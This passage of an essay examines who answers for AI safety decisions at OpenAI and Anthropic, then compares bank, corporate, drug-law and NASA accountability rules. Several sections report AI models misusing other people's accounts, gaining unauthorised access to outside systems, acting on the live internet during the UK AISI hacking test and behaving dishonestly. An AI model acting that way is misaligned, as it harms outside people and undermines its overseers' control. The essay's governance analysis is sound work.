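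OpenAI's critics object more to how slowly it disclosed other incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) accuses OpenAI of keeping at least one quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, and of refusing to tell members of Congress about others. OpenAI gave a milder account in late July, saying that it had found a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's accounts, and that it was notifying the services concerned. Altman answered the complaint about delay himself, saying "We have not been as fast as we would have liked," but he did not explain what had taken so long.

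OpenAI did not blame Hugging Face or any of its own committees. The consequences for the company were delayed research and extra monitoring, which it estimated at about 20% of the computing power being monitored. The July and August posts mention no consequence for any individual.

### Who decided to pause

After the incident, OpenAI immediately stopped some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The August post attributes the slowdown to both the incident and early evidence that the unreleased Astra model might have reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. Yet the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to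 Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pause development at the Critical level.

A pause caused by an accident raises questions about who should have prevented the accident, while one required by policy needs little explanation. OpenAI gave both reasons, so it was not hiding the accident, but the remark to reporters played it down.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November that the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The August post does not name whoever decided on the first pause. It was presumably Altman or someone he had designated, since the *Preparedness Framework* leaves final decisions to leadership.

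One of the new rules could leave responsibility too diffuse. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, "those teams are expected to pause the activity". This resembles a volunteer's dilemma, because each team can stop a costly experiment but may hope that another will do it. OpenAI could avoid the problem by making one person on duty responsible for stopping the work, and it may well have done so internally.

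### The preparedness team

According to the disputed *Financial Times* report, OpenAI's preparedness team ended in late July, only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In its denial, OpenAI said that separate research leaders covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin had repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment, but later conceded that this was a mistake and added the denial. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

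Both sides describe senior staff who each take charge of one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether a team still exists above them. Such a team matters because a model can be dangerous in a way that falls between two specialists' areas. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had a view of all the risks. If Jain does have that view, the arrangement may even be clearer than before, since OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom this work reported.

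Neither account shows that the company wanted to obscure who had been responsible for the July test. The reported motive for reorganising was to streamline before a stock-market listing, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Still, the timing looks bad, and reorganising is a well-known way to make past decisions harder to trace.

### Three dismissed employees and three oversight bodies

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Koch quotes the company's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch and his co-authors saw a contradiction, because Altman had recently welcomed the idea of giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

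In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak says he tried to follow company policies that were still changing during the investigation. Wang says the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's email, that she opened a sensitive message by accident, and that she reported this within minutes. Balesni says he was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and that board members and top executives knew.

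OpenAI's statement and the letter cannot both be complete, but both could be partly true. An employee can act in good faith under a vague rule and still share something the company had a right to protect. Balesni's claim is the easiest to check, because any directors and executives who discussed his outside contacts with him can say what they allowed. If they did allow the contacts, they would share responsibility for them.

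The letter is addressed to the SSC, the SAG and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, on the ground that all three hold "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The employees understandably wrote to all three. The SAG knows the technical work but depends on leadership. The SSC is more independent, but its power to halt a release does not help someone who has lost a job. OpenAI's published rules give neither body express authority over dismissals. But writing to three bodies at once lets each assume that another will take up the complaint. The employees could have asked one body to reply by a set date and copied in the other two.

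The letter does not name whoever decided on the dismissals. Its main concern is that the remaining colleagues no longer know which outside contacts are safe. That uncertainty would weaken oversight even if all three dismissals were justified, because committees and outside evaluators learn about problems largely from such employees.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the promise had always had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second also allowed this when a rival was about to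 pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

As with any change to the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose this one, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic's published change log gives the date and calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite, but it doesn't record the directors' votes or the trustees' advice, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a trustee supported or opposed the change.

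The person who most plainly accepted responsibility for the change had no formal role in proposing or approving it. Holden Karnofsky, an employee who had advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote, "I take significant responsibility for this change." In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that he had pushed for it for about a year and led the drafting. He defends it at length, and he also answered critics in the discussion that followed. This is much better than an unsigned announcement. But he stressed that he was giving his own views and not Anthropic's, and it was the board that had approved the change. (He is married to Daniela Amodei, who now chairs the board, so he is also not a distant subordinate.)

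Anthropic's main justification, as Williams and Freund summarise it, was that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful competitors. This is the excuse that someone else would have done it, though it may also be true. Karnofsky put more weight on flaws in the old policy. He thought it set some requirements that Anthropic could not meet in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, and that this put pressure on the company's risk assessments. He also wrote that Anthropic was to blame for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

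People disagree about whether the decision was a mistake. Williams and Freund disliked it at first, then came to think it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports. They also suggest that it could have required the board to sign off on models above a certain capability level, with little added burden.

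The new wording still made Anthropic harder to hold to account. Under the old wording, a critic could ask why Anthropic had not paused if the risk was too high. Now the company must explain why the benefits justify the risk, and critics will find it much harder to show that such an explanation has failed.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected partners for defensive work. In the summary of the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the increase in capabilities had "led us to decide" not to make it generally available. Amodei announced the restriction himself on social media, according to gentic.news.

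Amodei is the most likely decision-maker, but the policy does not prove it, because Anthropic said the policy had not required the restriction. The company also said it generally puts updates to its risk analysis through the same process as a Risk Report, so Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably approved the analysis of Mythos Preview, though not necessarily the restriction.

A critic's post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that Anthropic broke its own rule about publishing such an analysis. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a suspected breach like this anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets quarterly updates, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether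 the company followed its main procedures. Outsiders cannot use the staff reporting process, so they can only publish their complaints and hope that the reviewer agrees.

Nobody had much reason to shift blame for the restriction, since it was a cautious decision. It at least shows that a company can hold back a model without a veto from an outside body.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested several models' hacking ability in July 2026. Some of the models took actions on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) and other outlets. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI found no resulting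 harm.

Neither AISI nor Anthropic put much blame on the other, though each had grounds to. Anthropic could have blamed the test, since AISI had designed it, allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, and AISI could have replied that the model went beyond what it was asked to do. In August, AISI said that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). In October, AISI (2026) added that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. On the same day, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined Claude's behaviour in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model, and called its conduct in the worst one "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic did mention the internet access and the missing safeguards, but a fair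 account needed to include them.

Anthropic comes a little closer to blaming someone else for four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that one evaluation partner had built all four tests, and that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. But the company also admits that its first search missed one of the four incidents, and describes a second search through about 481 million transcripts.

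In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The timing alone does not show that the July test was the reason. The release shows AISI's limits as a forum, since a developer can apparently choose not to submit a model.

### What the episodes show together

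The table gives short answers to the five questions. "Unclear" means that the public accounts described above do not settle the point.

| Episode | Who had authority? | Who knew? | Who explained it publicly? | Who bore a consequence? | Did anyone point elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India test | Joint safety board | OpenAI's directors only later | Toner and Microsoft, later | Unclear | Toner criticised Altman |
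| Altman's dismissal | OpenAI's board | The directors who voted | The board, briefly; then an outside review | Altman, for four days; most of those directors | One director regretted his part |
| Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's management, presumably | The SSC afterwards; beforehand unclear | OpenAI, Pachocki and Altman | The company, in cost and delay | No |
| Preparedness team | OpenAI's management, presumably | Unclear | A spokesperson | Apparently nobody | No |
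| Three dismissals | OpenAI's management, presumably | Three oversight bodies, at least afterwards | OpenAI and the employees | The three employees | Balesni said superiors had known |
| Dropped commitment to pause | Anthropic's board | The LTBT, which the board had to consult | Anthropic and Karnofsky | Unclear | Yes, to rival companies |
| Mythos Preview | Amodei, probably | Unclear | Anthropic and Amodei | Unclear | No |
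| AISI test | AISI, for the test | Unclear | AISI and Anthropic | Unclear | Barely |

None of these cases matches the one that opened the discussion, in which several bodies approved a harmful release. The India test went ahead without the approval it needed, and the 2026 attacks happened during evaluations. Companies have placed most of their vetoes on release, but a capable model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. A committee that wants to prevent such damage also needs authority over testing.

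The people who permanently lost their positions were directors who had tried to discipline a chief executive and employees who worked on safety. Calling them scapegoats would be premature, because the directors left after losing a struggle for control and OpenAI gave a separate reason for dismissing the employees, which the employees dispute. Still, anyone at OpenAI deciding whether to raise an objection has seen both groups lose their positions.

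The companies rarely blamed another committee, but their accounts of the 2026 incidents focus on what the models did. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This explanation may be technically correct, and engineers need it to prevent a repeat. But because a model can't be dismissed or asked to resign from a board, it doesn't replace an account of who approved the test, what they knew about the model and why they thought the precautions were enough.

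Eight episodes at two companies can't show how often shared authority leads to bad decisions, or whether one person deciding alone would have done better. The table includes only episodes that became public, so it would miss a dangerous release that a safety committee quietly stopped. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish much about it. The rules also changed between 2022 and 2026, so the older cases are weak evidence about the current rules.

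Even a few cases can refute a general claim. The India test shows that requiring an approval does not guarantee that anyone will ask for it, and Altman's return shows that a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be able to make the dismissal last a week. The AISI test counts against the assumption that organisations which share responsibility for a failure will always blame each other.

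## What happened where the law made named people answerable

Since 2016, British law has required banks to name a senior manager for each of their main responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban managers who do not take reasonable care. The rules have made it easier to find out who was in charge. Bankers say behaviour has improved, but regulators have punished few of them. In the United States, the heads of listed companies must personally certify their companies' accounts, and a court can convict the head of a food or drug company over a violation they knew nothing about. The main AI laws put their duties and penalties on companies, not on individual officers.

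### Why Britain assigned responsibilities to named bankers

British taxpayers rescued several banks in the financial crisis of 2008, at a cost that peaked at £133 billion. After traders were later found to have rigged Libor, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that top bankers had escaped accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Regulators could rarely get through this "accountability firewall" to take action against anyone.

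Regulators already had to approve people for certain senior posts. But a member of the commission told the House of Lords that this approval only controlled who got the jobs, and sometimes failed to do even that (Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013)). After the bank HBOS collapsed, the regulator fined only one executive, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. The commission thought the main responsibility lay higher up, with the chairman and two successive chief executives.

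The commission reasoned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", so it proposed that banks assign every key activity and risk to a senior person, who would formally accept responsibility for it. Boards and committees could still make decisions, and managers could still delegate tasks, but the named person would stay responsible.

It also tried to prevent some obvious evasions. Formal responsibilities had to match who really held power, so a bank could not name someone who had an impressive title but no authority. People could share a responsibility only if it came with an office they all held, such as a seat on the board. Anyone leaving a post would write a handover certificate explaining how they had carried out their responsibilities and what their successor should know. Without the certificate, a new manager could blame their predecessor, who could reply that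 the problem arose later.

### Statements, maps and the duty of responsibility

Parliament legislated for the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2013, and the regime began in March 2016. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks and insurers from failing, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets.

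Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that some responsibilities come with a particular job. The finance chief, for example, manages the firm's financial resources and reports on them to the board. The firm must allocate others, such as overseeing whistleblowing, to one of its senior managers. It also produces a responsibilities map of its whole system of management and governance. A regulator can use the map to find a risk that appears in nobody's statement, or one that two people each think the other is handling.

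After meeting a bank, supervisors also increasingly ask it to name the senior manager who will deal with a particular new risk. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

The duty of responsibility lets regulators penalise a senior manager when the firm breaks a rule. They must prove that the firm broke the rule, that the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The statement of responsibilities usually establishes which manager was responsible, which was hard to prove before the crisis.

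Under the commission's proposal, if a regulator successfully acted against a bank, the senior managers concerned would have had to prove that they had taken all reasonable steps. The law firm CMS questioned whether this was compatible with the presumption of innocence if criminal proceedings followed (CMS's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013)). Parliament enacted a reversed burden of proof in 2013, but the government announced in 2015 that it would drop the rule, and regulators never used it.

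Reversing the burden of proof has a reasonable justification, because managers know what they did and why. But it can also punish or spare managers according to how well they kept records rather than how carefully they acted. Regulators can demand a bank's documents anyway, so making named managers responsible probably helped them more than reversing the burden would have.

Parliament also made it a crime for senior managers to recklessly cause their bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years (Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Debate* (2016)). A manager who takes a reckless risk commits no crime under this law if the bank survives.

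### Whom the regulators have punished

The case closest to a bad release decision is that of Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. In April 2018, the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by another company, and the move disrupted service for millions of them. Abarca had assured TSB's board that the other company was ready. According to the Bank of England, he had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing the company's ability to do the work or that it obtained enough assurance of the company's readiness. He also had not thought hard enough about whether to investigate further before reassuring the board. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) set his fine at £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

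People at the hypothetical AI company relied on one another in a similar chain, and the Abarca case shows how a regulator can prevent such reliance from being an excuse. Abarca could not defend himself by saying he had relied on the supplier, because checking the supplier was part of his job.

Yet the regulators fined no director or chief executive over the IT migration, although the board had approved it. A review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May had criticised the board for not asking enough questions. The bank paid £48.65 million (Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023)), roughly 600 times what Abarca paid.

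The PRA faulted Abarca, a senior executive, for his own conduct, so he was not simply a scapegoat. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the case left open whether a senior manager could also be liable for subordinates' failings. If regulators always look for the manager who personally gave the bad assurance, they will tend to find specialists rather than the chief executives who set the deadlines.

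UK financial regulators have punished one prominent chief executive, Jes Staley of Barclays, but for conduct that was easier to attribute to one person. In 2018, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him a total of £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later banned him from senior posts in finance because he had approved a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 (FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025)), but cut the FCA's proposed fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had withheld deferred shares he might have received (CMS's *Upper Tribunal Decision/FCA* (2025)).

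Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) recounts that the rules he broke over the letter concern integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure. The regulators did not have to decide whether he had supervised anyone properly or divide blame for a committee's decision. The case shows that a chief executive's position does not protect him, but it provides little evidence of how the regime handles the problem of many hands.

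Few cases of any kind had led to penalties by 2020. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and the cases it had finished mostly concerned older rules. In April 2022, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people under the regime, according to Macfarlanes. Opening an investigation does not establish wrongdoing, though it can be unpleasant enough to influence other managers.

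Firms seldom reported disciplining their own senior managers either. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, a number the PRA itself called modest. With about 7,850 senior management posts, that works out at one notification a year for every 2,200 posts.

Over the same period, firms reported 104 cases involving certified staff, who are less senior but could still do serious harm in their jobs. It is unclear from these figures whether firms made scapegoats of them. Certified staff far outnumber senior managers at most large firms, so they could account for more of the cases even if each of them faced a lower risk.

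The PRA has responded to complaints about the small number of penalties by saying that it uses the regime mainly to supervise banks, not to punish people. This is fair up to a point, since answerability requires only that punishment be possible. A pay cut can also matter more to a banker than a fine. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

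### Whether bankers behave differently

In the PRA's survey for the 2020 evaluation, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Few banks would be likely to tell their regulator that its flagship policy had failed, and the PRA itself advises caution about the answers. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms. This objection is weaker, because a sample of about 120 firms can be quite informative if the firms are typical and answer honestly.

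The trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and found them more cautious about risk (Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*). Caution was part of the law's aim, but a bank can be too cautious, for example by refusing loans to sound businesses.

A survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, is more useful because the employees were judging their bosses. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019, the share had risen to 66%, which still left a third who did not agree. The survey had also expanded to more employees, and memories of earlier scandals were fading, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with the regime.

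Researchers cannot easily get better evidence, because the rules began for all British banks at once, leaving no similar banks to compare them with. Insurers came fully under the rules in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later, which would allow some comparisons, but those businesses differ from banks in many other ways.

Experiments on accountability at least suggest when such rules should work. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed them in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that being accountable does not reliably make people think better. It helps most when people learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares how they reached the decision. People who already know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already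 decided look for justifications.

The British regime meets several of these conditions. Managers accept their responsibilities in advance, and the legal test is whether they took reasonable steps, not whether things went well. But the regulator's preferences are often known, so a manager may still write what the regulator wants to read.

### Paperwork, recruitment and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

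Many firms complain about the paperwork. They must assess every certified employee each year and issue a certificate. Large firms told the government that this meant thousands of assessments with little obvious benefit. Some said the certificate had become a formality (HM Treasury, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). The government, the FCA and the PRA want to halve the regime's burden.

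In April 2026, the regulators made the changes that did not need new legislation, and the Treasury set out the changes it wanted Parliament to make. Parliament would remove the annual certificate from the statute and let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. It would also repeal the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities, leaving the regulators to set the requirements in their own rules. The bill to make these changes had passed the House of Lords and reached its committee stage in the Commons by late November (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

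On 22 October, the regulators published proposals for using these new powers. The FCA expects the proposals to end formal certification for about 139,000 people and to save firms £229.9 million a year, or 53% of what the regime costs them, which implies a full cost of around £434 million a year (EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026)). The FCA admits that it may lose information and some ability to prevent harm. It proposes to keep the duty of responsibility, including for senior managers appointed by notification.

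Critics of the paperwork have mostly won the argument about certificates but have not persuaded the government to stop naming senior managers. An AI company with ten senior decision-makers could copy only the naming of senior managers, writing ten statements of responsibilities without assessing thousands of employees every year.

Lawyers have warned that replacing approval with notification could let in "bad apples" (Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*). The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate by the time of its 2020 evaluation, but firms withdrew 98 of roughly 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020. Some firms probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, and notification would remove that pressure.

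People had also worried that good candidates would refuse jobs that could end in a personal fine. Most firms told the PRA that they could still recruit people with the skills they needed. Some had trouble attracting people from outside finance, especially in information technology, though demand for such people was high anyway. Nobody had counted the candidates who declined, which weakens the evidence. AI companies could have the same trouble with technology specialists, since they would be looking for much the same people.

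### Signing the accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify each of their company's financial reports. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, and confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report risks ten years in prison, or 20 if they did so wilfully.

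A chief executive can no longer argue that the accounts were someone else's job, but not knowing they were false is still a defence. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. All five finance chiefs who had served under him pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and several testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

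Many chief executives now ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about their own parts of the accounts. This alerts chief executives to problems earlier, but it also lets them point to those managers' signatures if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

The act is stricter about pay. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief can be made to return bonuses and profits on share sales from the year after the false report, even if someone else committed the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although regulators had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. A rule like this gives executives less reason to stay ignorant of misconduct, without treating innocent ones as criminals.

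Investors seem to have learned little from the signatures. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), studied the large companies whose executives had to certify their accounts by August 2002. Share prices barely reacted, whether or not the executives certified on time. Having to sign might still have made executives check the accounts more carefully without investors noticing.

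Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) that companies increasingly used accounting adjustments to flatter their profits until 2002, and then did so less. But after that they flattered profits more through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Certification can't explain the whole change, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also tightened auditing and the scandals had frightened companies. The study suggests a danger in making an executive certify one narrow thing. If an AI company's chief executive had to certify the tests done before a release, the company might take more risks with models that only its own staff used.

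### Convicting officers without proof of intent

American food and drug law goes further than either of these systems. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, without requiring proof that he knew about them. The jury could not agree on whether to convict the company. The Court held that everyone with a responsible share in the transaction commits the offence, so several officers can be guilty at once.

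In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court applied the idea to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. Park asked his staff, heard that a vice-president was dealing with the problem, and did nothing more. When the inspectors came back, they found rodents again. Park was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can escape liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park had already received warnings about another warehouse, so he had reason to doubt that delegating was enough.

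This doctrine suits shared authority better than any of the others, because a person's liability doesn't depend on how many other people could have acted. If it applied to the hypothetical AI company, prosecutors could charge the chief executive and the members of the safety committee without first deciding which of them was most to blame. The trustees might argue that they were powerless, since they could not stop a release directly.

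The obvious objection to this kind of liability is that it can make criminals of people who did nothing wrong. The offence is usually a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison, and prosecutors choose their cases carefully. Still, Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an egg company, each received three months in prison after its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated, and a divided appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

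Such prosecutions are too rare to show whether the threat of them makes companies safer, but at least one case is discouraging. In 2007, three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers over the company's misleading marketing and agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million. In 2020, the company pleaded guilty to further crimes, most of them committed after the executives' convictions.

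### What AI laws require of individuals

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the British responsibilities map. Its safety chapter includes a commitment to allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The code distinguishes four kinds of work. Someone, for example a committee of the board, must oversee how the company manages these risks. Someone else, such as the head of research, must manage them. A third person or team, perhaps under a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Internal or external auditors then check whether the arrangements work. Signatories must give all these people enough staff, money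 and access to information.

This is more specific than most companies' own policies, and it should prevent the head of research from being the only person who checks the research. But the code gives job titles only as examples, and a company need not name a person who has accepted each responsibility. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot fine an individual who neglects a responsibility they accepted.

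California's SB 53 requires each of the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes its internal governance, but the framework does not have to name an officer for each risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the developer for each violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires the company to give its officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports. Delaware law already gives officers and directors a duty to respond to warnings, and these summaries make it harder for them to plead ignorance if stockholders sue.

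California had considered making individuals more accountable. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made companies designate senior staff responsible for compliance. An earlier draft required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but the bill's sponsors removed that provision before the final vote.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Lawmakers then rewrote the act largely on California's model, and the revised version takes effect in January 2027. Penalties fall on the developer and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

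US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced that month, would let people sue developers over harm from defective AI products. Neither bill, as introduced, creates a specific duty or penalty for the officer who approves a release.

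| Law or proposal | Does it put a specific duty on an individual officer? | Can it penalise that officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime (UK banks) | Yes, to take reasonable steps | Yes: a fine or a ban, and prison for recklessly causing a bank to fail |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (US listed companies) | Yes, to certify the accounts | Yes: prison for knowing falsehood, and loss of pay even without fault |
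| US food and drug law | Yes, to prevent or correct violations | Yes: a fine or prison, without proof of intent |
| EU code of practice | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
| Risk Evaluation Act and AI LEAD Act (US bills, as introduced) | No | No |

An AI company could pay every fine under these laws without identifying who approved a release. A $1 million penalty would matter little to a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars, but it could be very serious for an individual. Lawmakers could change this without copying the American food and drug rule. They could require each developer to name the officer responsible for release decisions and penalise that officer only for failing to take reasonable steps, as Britain does with bankers.

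## How a named decision-maker can work alongside several vetoes

A company can give several people the power to stop a release and still require one named officer to answer for going ahead. The people with vetoes then answer only for whether their own findings were sound. NASA divides responsibility in roughly this way. It adopted its present rules after losing two space shuttles, and the rules have not always worked.

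### Who approved the Challenger launch

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The launch had passed four levels of review. Contractors certified their own hardware, project managers at NASA's centres checked the contractors, the shuttle programme's managers in Houston checked the projects, and headquarters gave the final approval.

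The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre, who oversaw the boosters, challenged this advice on a conference call. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign a recommendation to launch. Another vice-president then signed it and faxed it to NASA.

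The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who made the final decision at headquarters, had heard nothing about the argument. Marshall's managers had treated it as a matter to settle at their own level. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the people deciding had known all the facts.

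The Challenger launch therefore had a final decision-maker, several vetoes and a signed recommendation, but no rule for getting the engineers' objection past the managers who disagreed with it. The fax mentioned that the O-rings would be colder than before, but not that the engineers still opposed the launch. Some of those engineers testified that NASA had seemed to want proof that the launch would fail, when normally a contractor had to show that it was safe.

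### How NASA accepts a risk today

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, after managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of possible damage to its wing. NASA (2013) traces two of its present rules to the investigation that followed. One set up independent technical authorities, and the other protects employees who disagree with a decision.

NASA's governance handbook (2023) requires up to three kinds of consent before the agency accepts a safety risk. The responsible programme, project or operations manager must formally accept it. The technical authorities for engineering, safety and health must concur on risks within their fields, which includes agreeing that the risk is acceptable. If people could get hurt, those who would take the risk, or their official spokesperson, must also agree to it, as must their supervisors. According to AcqNotes, a guide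 to defence procurement, the US military similarly requires a representative of a system's users to concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

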